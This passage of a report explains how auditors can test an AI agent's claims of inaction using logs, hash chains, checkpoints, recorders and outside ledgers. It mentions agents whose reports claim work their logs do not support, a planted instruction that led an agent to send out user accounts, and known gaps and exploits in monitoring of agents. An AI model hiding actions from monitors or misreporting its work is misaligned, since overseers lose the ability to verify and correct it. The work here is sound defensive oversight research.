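In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true. A configuration might be more useful for a claim of inaction. If an independent record showed that the agent had no means of sending email all month, the auditor could conclude that it sent none.

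In State B, the authorization server recorded a user's approval of email tx-19 at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded its delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, match in all the records. This email met the policy, but the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, so the auditor would still have to match the records for the rest.

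State C contradicts the claim that nothing happened. On 6 March, email tx-23 went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat interface. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete for the period in which a grant could have existed, the email broke the policy. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the verdict depends only on whether there was a grant.

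In State D, one hour of approval records is lost. The agent's entry for tx-31, the email from that hour, lists no grant, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

In State E, the agent's signed and hash-chained log lists three external emails with attachments, and the gateway lists four. Suppose the firm had claimed that the agent sent no such emails in March beyond the three in its log. The claim is true if a member of staff sent the fourth email from the agent's account, and false if the agent sent it by an unlogged route or its log lost the entry. The two logs would look the same in every case, so the verdict is undecidable. The signature doesn't settle this, and without a checkpoint held outside the firm, it doesn't even rule out that somebody rewrote the whole chain and signed it again. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message. A record identifying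 the agent as the sender would contradict the claim. One identifying a colleague's mail program would support it, provided that every external email had to pass through the gateway and the gateway's log was complete.

### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have a similar problem when a company may have left something out of its accounts. The auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes *occurrence* (the recorded transactions took place and belong to the company) from *completeness* (the accounts include every transaction they should). ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that auditors test these in opposite directions. To test the occurrence of sales, they trace selected ledger entries back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test completeness, they start from the customer orders and check that each one reached the ledger.

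An auditor who starts from the ledger can't select an entry that was never recorded. If the agent log is empty, the auditor has no entries to test for occurrence and must instead start from gateway entries, file-server records or messages in recipients' inboxes and look for each one in the log.

Trained auditors sometimes check whether recorded debts are valid when they should be looking for unrecorded ones. ACCA describes audits that made this mistake by checking the amounts a company owed its suppliers against invoices. It recommends reviewing payments and invoices dated after the end of the accounting period, because an unrecorded debt may come to light when the company pays it. The auditor of an agent could similarly look for replies and delivery failures that arrive after the weekend. ACCA also suggests watching the client log in to online banking, in case it has an account that the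 auditors didn't know about. An agent may also have an email account that its auditor doesn't know about.

Zhao recommends reconciling the agent's log with an independent record in both directions. Checking the gateway's record against the log finds emails the log lacks, and checking the log against the gateway's record finds entries for emails the gateway never delivered. Zhao says that even this cannot prove that no action avoided every recorded path.

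### Putting a number on completeness

Nian and colleagues give exact formulas for coverage and fidelity. An action counts as covered if the record contains at least one recoverable detail about it:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least one recorded detail}}{\text{relevant actions that took place}}$$

Fidelity is an average over the covered actions only. The details required for each action are the minimum needed to reconstruct its outward effect.

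In State E, the agent's log records three of the four emails. If the agent sent the fourth, coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. If a colleague sent it, coverage is 1. Suppose that reconstructing an email requires four details, and the log has all four for two of the recorded emails and three for the other. Fidelity is then (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. Omitting an email that the agent sent lowers coverage but doesn't affect fidelity, so a high fidelity score is not evidence that the log is complete.

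The auditor can't calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes any actions the log lacks. The problem is worst when the log is empty. Nian and colleagues set coverage to 1 by convention if no relevant action took place, since there was nothing to record. If the agent sent one email and the log omitted it, coverage is 0. An empty log therefore has a coverage of either 1 or 0, and the auditor can't tell which without another source. The same weakness affects Nian and colleagues' measure of how many phases of a run the record shows.

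Nian and colleagues require an auditable system to meet a minimum coverage rate, which is set for each deployment. A threshold of 0.99 may be reasonable for a log used to investigate faults. It is less useful for supporting a claim of inaction, because a single email in the unrecorded 1% would make the claim false.

### When the assumptions fail

Relaxing Zhao's assumptions adds possible worlds and removes none, so records that could not support a claim under the original assumptions still can't. It also becomes harder to show that records contradict a claim, because the claim must now be false in the added worlds too.

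A real gateway might lose an entry, for example when its disk is full. The agent could then have sent an email that the gateway didn't record, so a sound rule can't return "supported" however reliable the gateway usually is. Most owners don't need that much certainty. If the gateway misses one email in a hundred, and the agent can't influence which one, an empty gateway log lowers the probability that the agent sent an email from 5% to about 0.05%. The owner could report this figure alongside the strict verdict. A gateway may also record one message twice after a failed delivery attempt, so the fourth entry in State E might not be a separate email.

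The agent might also avoid the gateway, perhaps by using a web form. The coverage corollary then applies, since the agent could break the policy without changing the gateway's log. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries on each recorded channel so that an omission leaves a gap. They accept that this establishes completeness only for that channel, and that an auditor must still make assumptions about unrecorded channels. The auditor can still support the narrower claim that no external email went through the gateway. To go further, the auditor needs evidence that the gateway is the only way out, which is more likely to come from the network's configuration than from any log of emails.

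Sardianos and colleagues also consider a recorder that colludes with the agent. In their view, a design can't defeat such a recorder within a single organisation's systems and can only make the false record conflict with records that other organisations keep. They report no measurements of how often this would work.

A gateway that can't identify the sender is mainly a problem when it has recorded something. In State E, the auditor can't attribute the extra email to the agent because the account is shared. If a complete gateway log showed no external email from any account all weekend, the auditor could conclude that the agent sent none through the gateway, even without knowing who uses which account. An empty list for the agent's usual account would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have had access to another one.

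Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an action matters in State C. The gateway shows that the email to the press went out, but only the agent's own log entry shows that the agent sent it. Somebody at the firm could have sent the document from the agent's account and written that entry to shift the blame. If the model allowed this, State C would be undecidable until another record identified the sender. The possibility is worth taking seriously. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records, and notes that a false decision record passes every check made on the record alone.

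Agents' descriptions of their own work may also include things the log does not show. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents with logs of their tool calls. They checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not place, and judged that the log supported 36. They chose the sample to include different verdicts from a model that had already judged the claims, so the result is not an error rate for agents' reports in general. Some of the other 63 claims may describe real actions that the log missed.

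The reports in that study contained 1,075 claims of inaction, such as an agent's statement that it had not modified a file. The study's matching rule counted such a claim as supported if the log had no entry involving the file. This is a practical way to score so many claims, but it assumes the log is complete. Under Zhao's rule, the same claims would be undecidable without evidence that the log would have shown a change to the file.

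## What do tamper-evident logs prove, and what can they omit?

A log is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a mismatch that an auditor can find. That protects its integrity. It can't establish completeness, as Zhao's proof showed, but some designs add devices that expose particular kinds of omission. Suppose the law firm's agent worked over another weekend and left this log:

| Entry | Time | Event |
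|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday 18:00 | Session starts |
| 2 | Saturday 10:05 | Agent renames a file |
| 3 | Saturday 10:20 | Agent emails a draft contract to a client |
| 4 | Sunday 15:10 | Agent emails the same draft to an unknown address |
| 5 | Sunday 15:30 | Agent checks the mailbox |

Suppose also that the agent sent an email at midnight on Saturday, and the harness never wrote an entry for it.

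### Linking the entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Storing each entry's hash beside it would do little, because somebody who edited the entry could replace the hash as well. A *hash chain* makes each hash depend on the one before:

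$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all five hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If somebody changed the recipient in entry 3, the recomputed $h_3$ won't match the stored one, so the auditor learns where the problem is.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a logging package for agents whose chain anyone can verify without a key or the vendor's permission. Because the check needs no secret, whoever controls the file can also recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards and leave a chain with no mismatch. To detect this, the auditor needs either a secret that this person lacks or a copy of the original $h_5$.

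### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, took the approach of using a secret. They wanted to protect the log of a machine that an intruder might later take over. In outline, the machine starts with a key $k_1$ that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses $k_1$ to compute a tag for entry 1, which nobody can produce without the key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

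$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only $k_6$. To forge a tag for an altered entry 3, the intruder would need $k_3$, but can't practically run the hash function backwards to get it. Cryptographers call this property *forward security*. The trusted computer still has $k_1$, so it can derive all the keys and check all the tags.

The scheme protects only entries made before the intrusion. From entry 6 onwards, the intruder has the current key and can write anything. It also fails if a copy of $k_1$ survives on the machine, for instance in a backup. If the law firm generated $k_1$ and kept it, the tags would protect the log against an agent that took over the harness on Sunday night, but not against the firm.

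Forward security gives only partial protection against *truncation*, or cutting entries off the end. If the intruder deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still have valid tags. The intruder can't write a replacement for entry 4, because $k_4$ is gone, so the log has to stop on Saturday morning. An auditor would notice this if they knew the agent was busy on Sunday, but not if they thought it might have been idle.

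### Checkpoints

The other approach is to give another party a *checkpoint*, a short fingerprint of the log at a given moment. For a hash chain, this can be the number of entries and the latest hash, here 5 and $h_5$. Anyone who later receives the log can count the entries, recompute the last hash and compare both with the checkpoint.

| What happened to the log | Check of the chain alone | Check against a checkpoint made after entry 5 |
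|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered entry 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Somebody altered entry 3 and recomputed the later hashes | Passes | Fails |
| Somebody cut off entries 4 and 5 | Passes | Fails |
| The harness never wrote the midnight email | Passes | Passes |

A checkpoint covers only entries that existed when the other party received it. If the firm's checkpoints went out at 15:00 and 16:00 on Sunday, somebody could have removed entries 4 and 5 in between, and the 16:00 checkpoint would have recorded a log of three entries. Arcaeon, which makes a logging tool with outside checkpoints, tells users to judge the protection by the longest gap between checkpoints rather than the average. A firm with hourly checkpoints that lost its connection for all of Saturday night would have no protection during those hours, even if its average gap was still about an hour.

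The log's operator could also keep two versions of the log and give different people checkpoints from different versions. Each person's checks would pass, and they would discover the problem only by comparing checkpoints. An outside log service that publishes a single sequence of checkpoints to everyone makes this comparison easier.

### Merkle trees

Proving that an old entry belongs under a recent checkpoint requires all the links after that entry in a hash chain, but far fewer hashes in a *Merkle tree*. A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, the *root*, serves as the checkpoint.

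In the five-entry log, the hashes of entries 1 and 2 combine into a hash $a$, and those of entries 3 and 4 into $b$. Then $a$ and $b$ combine into $c$, and $c$ combines with the hash of entry 5 to give the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor an *inclusion proof* made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, $a$, and the hash of entry 5. The auditor hashes entry 3, uses the proof to compute $b$, then $c$, then a root, and checks that this root equals the log's root.

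The saving is trivial with five entries, but each further level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

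A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log begins with exactly the entries of an older one. Suppose an auditor received a root on Saturday, when the log had three entries, and another on Monday, when it had five. The keeper supplies $a$ and the separate hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5. The auditor rebuilds Saturday's root from $a$ and the hash of entry 3, and Monday's root from all four hashes. If both match the roots the auditor received, nobody has changed or removed the first three entries since Saturday. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof at a large scale.

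Neither proof answers the owner's question about inaction, because showing that a log contains no external email normally means reading every entry. Crosby and Wallach proposed adding to each hash in the tree a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them is an external email. Auditors can then check search results for missing matches without reading the whole log, although somebody still has to check that the summaries are right. An empty result would show that the log has no such entry, but the agent could still have sent the midnight email without it being recorded.

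### What 2,000 detected changes measure

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) measured how much time a hash chain adds in a small Python library that records the steps of AI-assisted work. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add the same data to an ordinary list. The delay is unlikely to matter, because a model's reply usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds on one processor core.

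Nakrani also ran 2,000 trials, each of which built a new log, made one change to it and ran the check. The change was an edit to an event, a swap, a deletion or a forged insertion, with 500 trials of each. The log failed the check in all 2,000 trials, as it should have. Nakrani points out that this follows from the design of the chain, so the trials tested whether the code was correct.

The four kinds of change did not include truncation, which removes events from the end of the log. Deleting an event from the middle breaks the link to the next event, but nothing links back to the last event, so the check Nakrani describes would accept a log without it. The 500 deletions presumably all left at least one later event in place. Nakrani warns that somebody who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and leaves outside checkpoints to future work.

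Every trial also began with an event that was already in the log. The check compares the stored hashes with the events they cover, and an event that never entered the log has no hash to compare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and the harness records 950. All 950 entries will verify, and a million more trials of the same kind would provide no evidence about the other 50. Nakrani explicitly assumes that the software records events honestly when they occur.

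In the first section's worked example, one record in ten was lost before the audit, and an empty log left a 2.5% probability of an action. If a chain with outside checkpoints shows that every recorded entry has survived, the detection probability rises from 0.51 to 0.57, and the 2.5% falls to 2.2%. The benefit would be much greater if the owner suspected somebody of deleting entries, because the chance of an entry surviving would then have been well below 0.9.

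### Five devices against omission

Several proposed formats for agent logs are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. None of the drafts discussed here is a standard, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

Some of these formats include devices intended to expose omissions, and other devices are familiar from ordinary computing. The table lists five.

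| Device | Silence it turns into a visible gap | Silence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers from another party | A record goes missing after it got its number | The numbering party never learned of the event |
| Signed "nothing to report" messages | The recorder was off or cut off | A running recorder missed the event or left it out |
| An entry written before the action | The action started but has no recorded result | The action took a route that doesn't wait for an entry |
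| Start and end markers | A session or phase breaks off | Events between the markers, or a session with no markers |
| Receipts from counterparties | The other side recorded an event that the log lacks | No counterparty, or one that keeps no record |

### Who assigns the numbers

Sequence numbers in a log work like the numbers on cheques. If cheques 3 and 5 have come back from the bank, the owner knows to ask about cheque 4. Entries missing from the end of the log leave no such gap, but an auditor will still know to ask about them if another party issues the numbers and keeps a record of the last one.

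*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI agents. SCITT is an IETF architecture in which an outside service keeps an append-only log of signed statements and returns a receipt for each. In Emirdag's version, the organisation that runs the agent signs a record of each important action and submits it to an independent custodian. The custodian's receipt includes the record's number, its hash and the time of admission. An auditor checks the contents, the chain, the signature and the numbering, and the check fails if a record's number isn't one more than the previous record's.

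Emirdag writes that a gap in the numbers is evidence of suppression even when the software that captures the records is compromised. This holds only if the missing record already had a number. The draft allows two numbering arrangements, and in both, a record can be left out without creating a gap. In one, the operator's software numbers the records before submission, so if it omits the midnight email, the next email gets the number it would have had. In the other, the custodian assigns numbers on arrival, so an email that nobody submits never gets one.

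To expose the midnight email, the issuer has to number actions instead of records. The mail gateway could number every outgoing message and return the number to the harness for the log. The weekend's three emails would be messages 1, 2 and 3, and the log would contain only 1 and 3.

Accidental failures can also create gaps. Emirdag's custodian must reject a record submitted more than 300 seconds after capture, which makes it harder to add records afterwards. But if the firm's connection failed for ten minutes, records from the first few minutes would arrive too late. On a strict reading of the rule, the custodian would have to refuse them, leaving a gap that would look much like suppression to the auditor.

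The numbering is also separate for each agent identifier. If the agent had a second identifier that the auditor didn't know about, actions under it would leave no gap in the first sequence. The draft requires records only for "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. It recommends, but does not require, treating every action with outside consequences as material. An operator could decide that renaming a file isn't material, and the custodian would then receive no record of it.

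### Reporting that nothing happened

A signed message sent at fixed intervals, often called a *heartbeat*, distinguishes a recorder that has nothing to record from one that has stopped working. The harness could sign a message every hour with the time, the number of entries so far and the latest hash, and send it to another party, so each message would also be a checkpoint. If the 03:00 message doesn't arrive, the owner knows something may have failed between the 02:00 and 04:00 messages and can concentrate on other records from those two hours.

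The hourly mailbox checks in the weekend log at the start of the report gave the owner weak evidence that the logger was working at those moments, but didn't show what it did in between. An outage from 02:05 to 02:55 would leave no trace between hourly heartbeat messages unless each message also included how long the logger had been running without a restart. The receiving party can send a random number each hour for the harness to include, so that nobody can prepare the messages in advance.

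Heartbeats alone can't expose the midnight email. At 01:00 the harness would correctly report that the log still had three entries, and the auditor couldn't tell that it should have had four. The heartbeat becomes useful if it later emerges that the gateway delivered an email at midnight. The owner can then largely rule out that the recorder had stopped working, and ask why it missed the email.

### Writing the entry first

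If the harness writes an entry only after an action, a crash between the two leaves the action unrecorded. Databases handle a similar problem with *write-ahead logging*, which means writing each change to a log before applying it.

Sharif's draft *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) now includes a similar requirement. The March version had no rule about timing, but the August version requires an advance entry whenever a policy check blocks a decision or refers it to a person. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that changes something outside the system. Such an action gets two entries, one for the permission and one for the result. If the second is missing, the auditor knows which action to investigate.

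A permission entry does not show that the action took place. In Sharif's format, an advance entry with the outcome "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed, but the agent might have crashed before acting. An auditor checking a claim of inaction can tolerate this error because it leads to extra questions rather than missed emails. For systems outside the high-risk class, the draft lets the harness record permitted actions afterwards. If the law firm's agent is outside that class, a crash after sending could leave an email without an entry.

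The label that marks an entry as coming first is part of the entry, so a careless or dishonest writer could get it wrong. Sharif's draft offers an optional check, a signed timestamp from an outside authority, which shows that the entry existed by a certain time. The auditor can compare that time with the gateway's delivery time. The draft estimates that each timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign an entry.

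Advance entries expose deliberate omission only if the action can't proceed without one. In Certificate Transparency, browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from public logs to include it, so a certificate that no log has accepted is of little use against their users. For an agent, the gateway could refuse to send an email until it has a receipt for the matching entry. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, proposes a signed permit that records whether a policy allowed the action and is tied to the exact bytes of the request. A permit for Saturday's email to the client would not match Sunday's email to the unknown address. The gateway would still have to require the permit, and the agent would need to have no other way to send email.

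### Markers for the start and end

Nian and colleagues suggest marking when each phase begins and ends, which would let an auditor see that a phase took place even if it contains no actions. Sharif's draft applies the idea to whole sessions. Each session must open with a start entry, which should list the tools available to the agent, and should close with an end entry. The end entry contains a hash over the whole session and should give the number of entries.

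If the weekend log had ended with such an entry, cutting off its tail would have removed that entry too. The session would then be what Sharif calls "orphaned", with a start and no end. An outside party that kept the final hash could show that the session had once been complete. Without that copy, the session may have been orphaned by either a crash or a truncation. Sharif recommends that monitoring software add a substitute end entry to orphaned sessions, marked as crash recovery. An auditor should be wary of that label, because the software would also attach it to a truncated log.

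Markers also help when an agent splits its work. Under the draft, each parallel branch gets its own session, and the parent session has to record a reference to it. An auditor who finds a reference but no matching session knows that a log is missing. Work done without opening a session leaves no reference, so the midnight email would go unrecorded between the two markers.

### Entries without their contents

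Privacy rules can leave an auditor with an intact entry that contains little information. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores only their hashes. Entry 4 would show that the agent called its email tool, with a hash in place of the recipient and the text. Anyone with the exact original request could hash it and confirm a match, so the firm would need to store the requests separately.

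Under the same draft, a firm that has to delete an entry, perhaps after a request under data protection law, replaces it with a *tombstone*. The tombstone keeps the entry's position, time, type and original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. The auditor can see that the firm removed a tool call and what reason it gave, but can no longer see what the call did.

### Records held by the other side

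An agent's action can also involve another party, such as the recipient of an email or the bank that handles a payment. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party keep its own record. The user's side records the request, the agent records its decisions and actions, and the service records the call as it arrived. A shared identifier travels with the request so that an auditor can match the records.

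In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Even if the agency's agent kept no record of choosing that fare, the airline's record would show the order it received. For the law firm, the gateway's record would likewise show the midnight email and the recipient's address, which is missing from entry 4.

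The match depends partly on the agent passing the identifier to each service it calls. If the agent left it out, an auditor who searched by identifier would miss the call. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want services to tie their records to the agent's login credential, so a search by that credential should still find the call unless the agent used someone else's credential.

Emirdag's custodian issues a receipt to confirm that it received a record, so it can't report an order if nobody submitted a record of it. The airline, as the counterparty, confirms that it received the order itself. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses "receipt" differently, for the agent's own signed record. Registering that record with an outside service protects against truncation, but only once the record exists.

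Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles. Emirdag likewise accepts that an operator and a custodian who work together can suppress records undetected. Some actions also have no counterparty to ask. If the agent renames a file on the machine it runs on, that machine may keep the only record.

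## Where must a recorder sit, and who should hold its records?

The harness never logged the midnight email, so applying cryptography to its log could not have revealed the email. A recorder elsewhere could have caught it if the email had to pass that recorder. James Anderson specified this kind of component, the *reference monitor*, in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource. Anderson required that it be always invoked, so that no program can bypass it, that it be tamperproof, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test in full.

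The requirements for a reference monitor also suit a recorder, although a reference monitor can refuse requests and many recorders only record actions. A recorder can keep a complete record if every action must pass through it, and it can protect the record's integrity if nobody can tamper with it. It should also be small enough for an outsider who relies on either property to check its code.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 design principles include *complete mediation* (checking every access to every object) and *compromise recording* (reliably recording the breaches that a system can't prevent). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies both to AI agents. In this design, software checks each step of an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, and an action goes ahead only if every control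 that applies to it has responded. If the recorder is one of those controls, its failure stops the action, so an outage can't hide an action that needed the recorder's response. Tallam has measured only the core of the policy engine and leaves testing the full system with live agents to later work.

Working systems can fall well short of "always invoked". In summer 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's software for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable was eligible for monitoring. If the monitor caught every action in the eligible traffic, and an action was equally likely to occur anywhere in the traffic, then a monitor that recorded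 no action would lower the probability that one had occurred from 5% to between 0.3% and 1.3%.

METR also found settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor. The average coverage would be irrelevant for an agent that used one of these. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the patches.

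### Following one tool call outward

Suppose the law firm's agent calls a tool that runs a script. The script renames a draft contract on the local disk and then emails it to a client. Recorders in six places could each capture part of this.

| Where the recorder sits | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text | The request to run the script | Whether the script ran and what it did | Whoever stores the text, such as the firm or the model's provider |
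| The harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the output it returned | Anything the script did without reporting it | The team that runs the agent |
| The operating system | The new process, the renaming and the network connection | The reason for them, and often the contents of encrypted traffic | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| The hypervisor | Disk writes and network packets | Which file or program they belong to, unless it can work this out | Whoever runs the physical host |
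| The mail gateway | The account, recipient, attachment and time | The renaming | The team that runs the gateway |
| The client's mail server | The email that arrived | The renaming, and emails to anybody else | The client's IT staff |

The harness cannot follow the work once the script starts, because it receives only what the script returns. An operating-system recorder can follow the script but reveals little about its purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine both views. It uses eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to record new processes, opened files and network connections. It also captures the model's prompts and replies in readable form, at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them. It then links a reply to the events that follow it, based on which process started which, how soon the events came, and whether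 names in the reply reappear in the system calls.

In one test of AgentSight, an agent told to build a software project came across planted instructions and sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model read those and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. On three ordinary coding jobs, recording added an average of 2.9% to the running time. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how many actions AgentSight misses, and an owner would need that number before treating a lack of records as evidence that the agent did nothing. AgentSight's filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants, so it would probably miss work that an already running program did on the agent's behalf.

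AgentSight also runs on the agent's own machine, so its record is only as safe as that machine's administrator account. A reviewer could read its roughly 6,000 lines of Rust and C, but it depends on a kernel with tens of millions of lines, so it falls far short of Anderson's third requirement of being small enough to test in full.

A *hypervisor* is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. A recorder there should survive even if somebody takes over the operating system inside the agent's virtual machine, but its records carry very little meaning. The renaming appears only as a change to a few disk blocks, and recovering the file name from them requires information about how the file system arranges its data. If the virtual machine encrypts its disk, even that may not work.

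At the mail gateway the email is readable again, with its recipient and attachment, but the renaming is not visible because it happened only on the machine.

The service that receives a request can keep a record outside the agent's control, but the owner has to know what that record covers. Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive*, a vendor's blog post, notes that Amazon's cloud service writes its own log, CloudTrail, and retains every management event. Logging for events on individual stored objects, which are closest to what an agent's tool calls touch, is off by default and costs extra. An owner who never switched it on would see the same empty list whether the agent had overwritten a hundred stored files or none.

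Matching records from different places depends on a shared identifier, such as the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call and Who Can See It* points out that without one, nobody can join a provider's record that identifies an account, a gateway's that identifies a session and a machine's that identifies a process. The shared identifier matters less when all the records are complete and empty. But if the gateway's record shows an unexpected email, the owner will want to know which process sent it.

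### What attestation proves

An outsider who reads these records has to trust that the recorder was the program its owner described. *Attestation* is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it. A protected chip stores the hashes and signs them with a key that should never leave the chip. The outsider sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed answer, which prevents the owner from replaying an old one. If the signature is valid and the hashes match a version of the recorder that the outsider has reviewed, the machine loaded that version.

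A matching hash does not show that the recorder works. If the reviewed version has a bug that drops one event in ten, the buggy program will pass the check every time. The hash usually dates from when the program loaded, so it may not reveal that somebody exploited a flaw an hour later. If the hash leaves out the configuration, somebody could switch off part of the recording without changing it. The check also depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys secret.

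Attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. The agent might have had access to a second machine, or a route to the internet that bypassed the recorder. For the law firm, repeated attestation checks by the outsider could support the claim that the gateway ran the expected logging software all weekend, but they couldn't show that every email went through it.

### A log kept outside the harness

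Dai and colleagues built a recorder that comes fairly close to meeting Anderson's requirements and measured what it caught. They ran coding agents in a sandbox and recorded activity at two points the harness couldn't bypass, in a separate ledger. On the model side, a proxy logged every request from the harness and every reply from the model. On the environment side, the sandbox logged every process that started and every file that changed. A program outside the harness's control wrote the ledger, chained its rows with hashes and had a public service timestamp the latest row.

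A simple program then checks the ledger against the harness's record, and the record against the ledger. It caught all 28 falsified records that had passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew exactly what was false. In later tests the program read one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
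|---|---|---|
| Five formats, from runs with a second vendor's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with a third vendor's model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the top row makes the program look more accurate than it is. Harnesses legitimately add some text of their own, and the researchers wrote some of the exemptions for that text after reading these records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115. The other two rows don't have this problem. Omissions matter most to an auditor checking for inaction, and the program found 72 of the 74 in the top two rows.

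The researchers also enforced the conditions the ledger relies on. In the 84 runs with the third vendor's model, the proxy was the only way out to the network, and no other outside connection succeeded. The harness had no access to the ledger's database. To check for tampering by the operator, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format, but it also uses standard components that somebody would have to trust.

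One experiment shows why the ledger needs to record at both the model and the environment. The researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the model side of the ledger. The environment side had logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. Comparing the two sides exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 controls.

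Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that the program would accept. The model found one gap, and the program accepted all 35 entries that used it. After a one-line repair, all 50 further attempts failed. This result is encouraging about invented entries but less so about missing ones, because the model was not trying to hide an action from the ledger.

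The ledger records a command's exit code but not its full output, so it can't check a run's last output, which never goes back to the model. The tests used a single operator and covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. An agent working over a weekend would produce far more data, and the ledger as stored was already 2.78 times the size of the records it checked.

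### The cost of recording first

An auditor learns more from an empty log if an action can't start until the recorder has handled the request. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Aegis reads each tool call's arguments, applies the owner's policies, and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision.

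Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them, including the round trip to the policy service. At the median, 1,000 calls would lose about eight seconds in total, while a single model reply typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which may bother users more than the delay. It still sits close to the harness, so it would record the request to run the law firm's script, but it would record the renaming only if the script's arguments or output mentioned it.

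If no recorder was in place, the agents' output may still contain some information about who wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint document, even without names or logs. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens (the word fragments that models produce). In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 22% to 24% for attribution to individual agents, while the alternatives scored at most 4%.

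This identifies who wrote the text, but not what actions each agent took. If an agent renamed a file and wrote nothing about it, an auditor can't reconstruct the missing tool call from the other agents' paragraphs.

### Who holds the records

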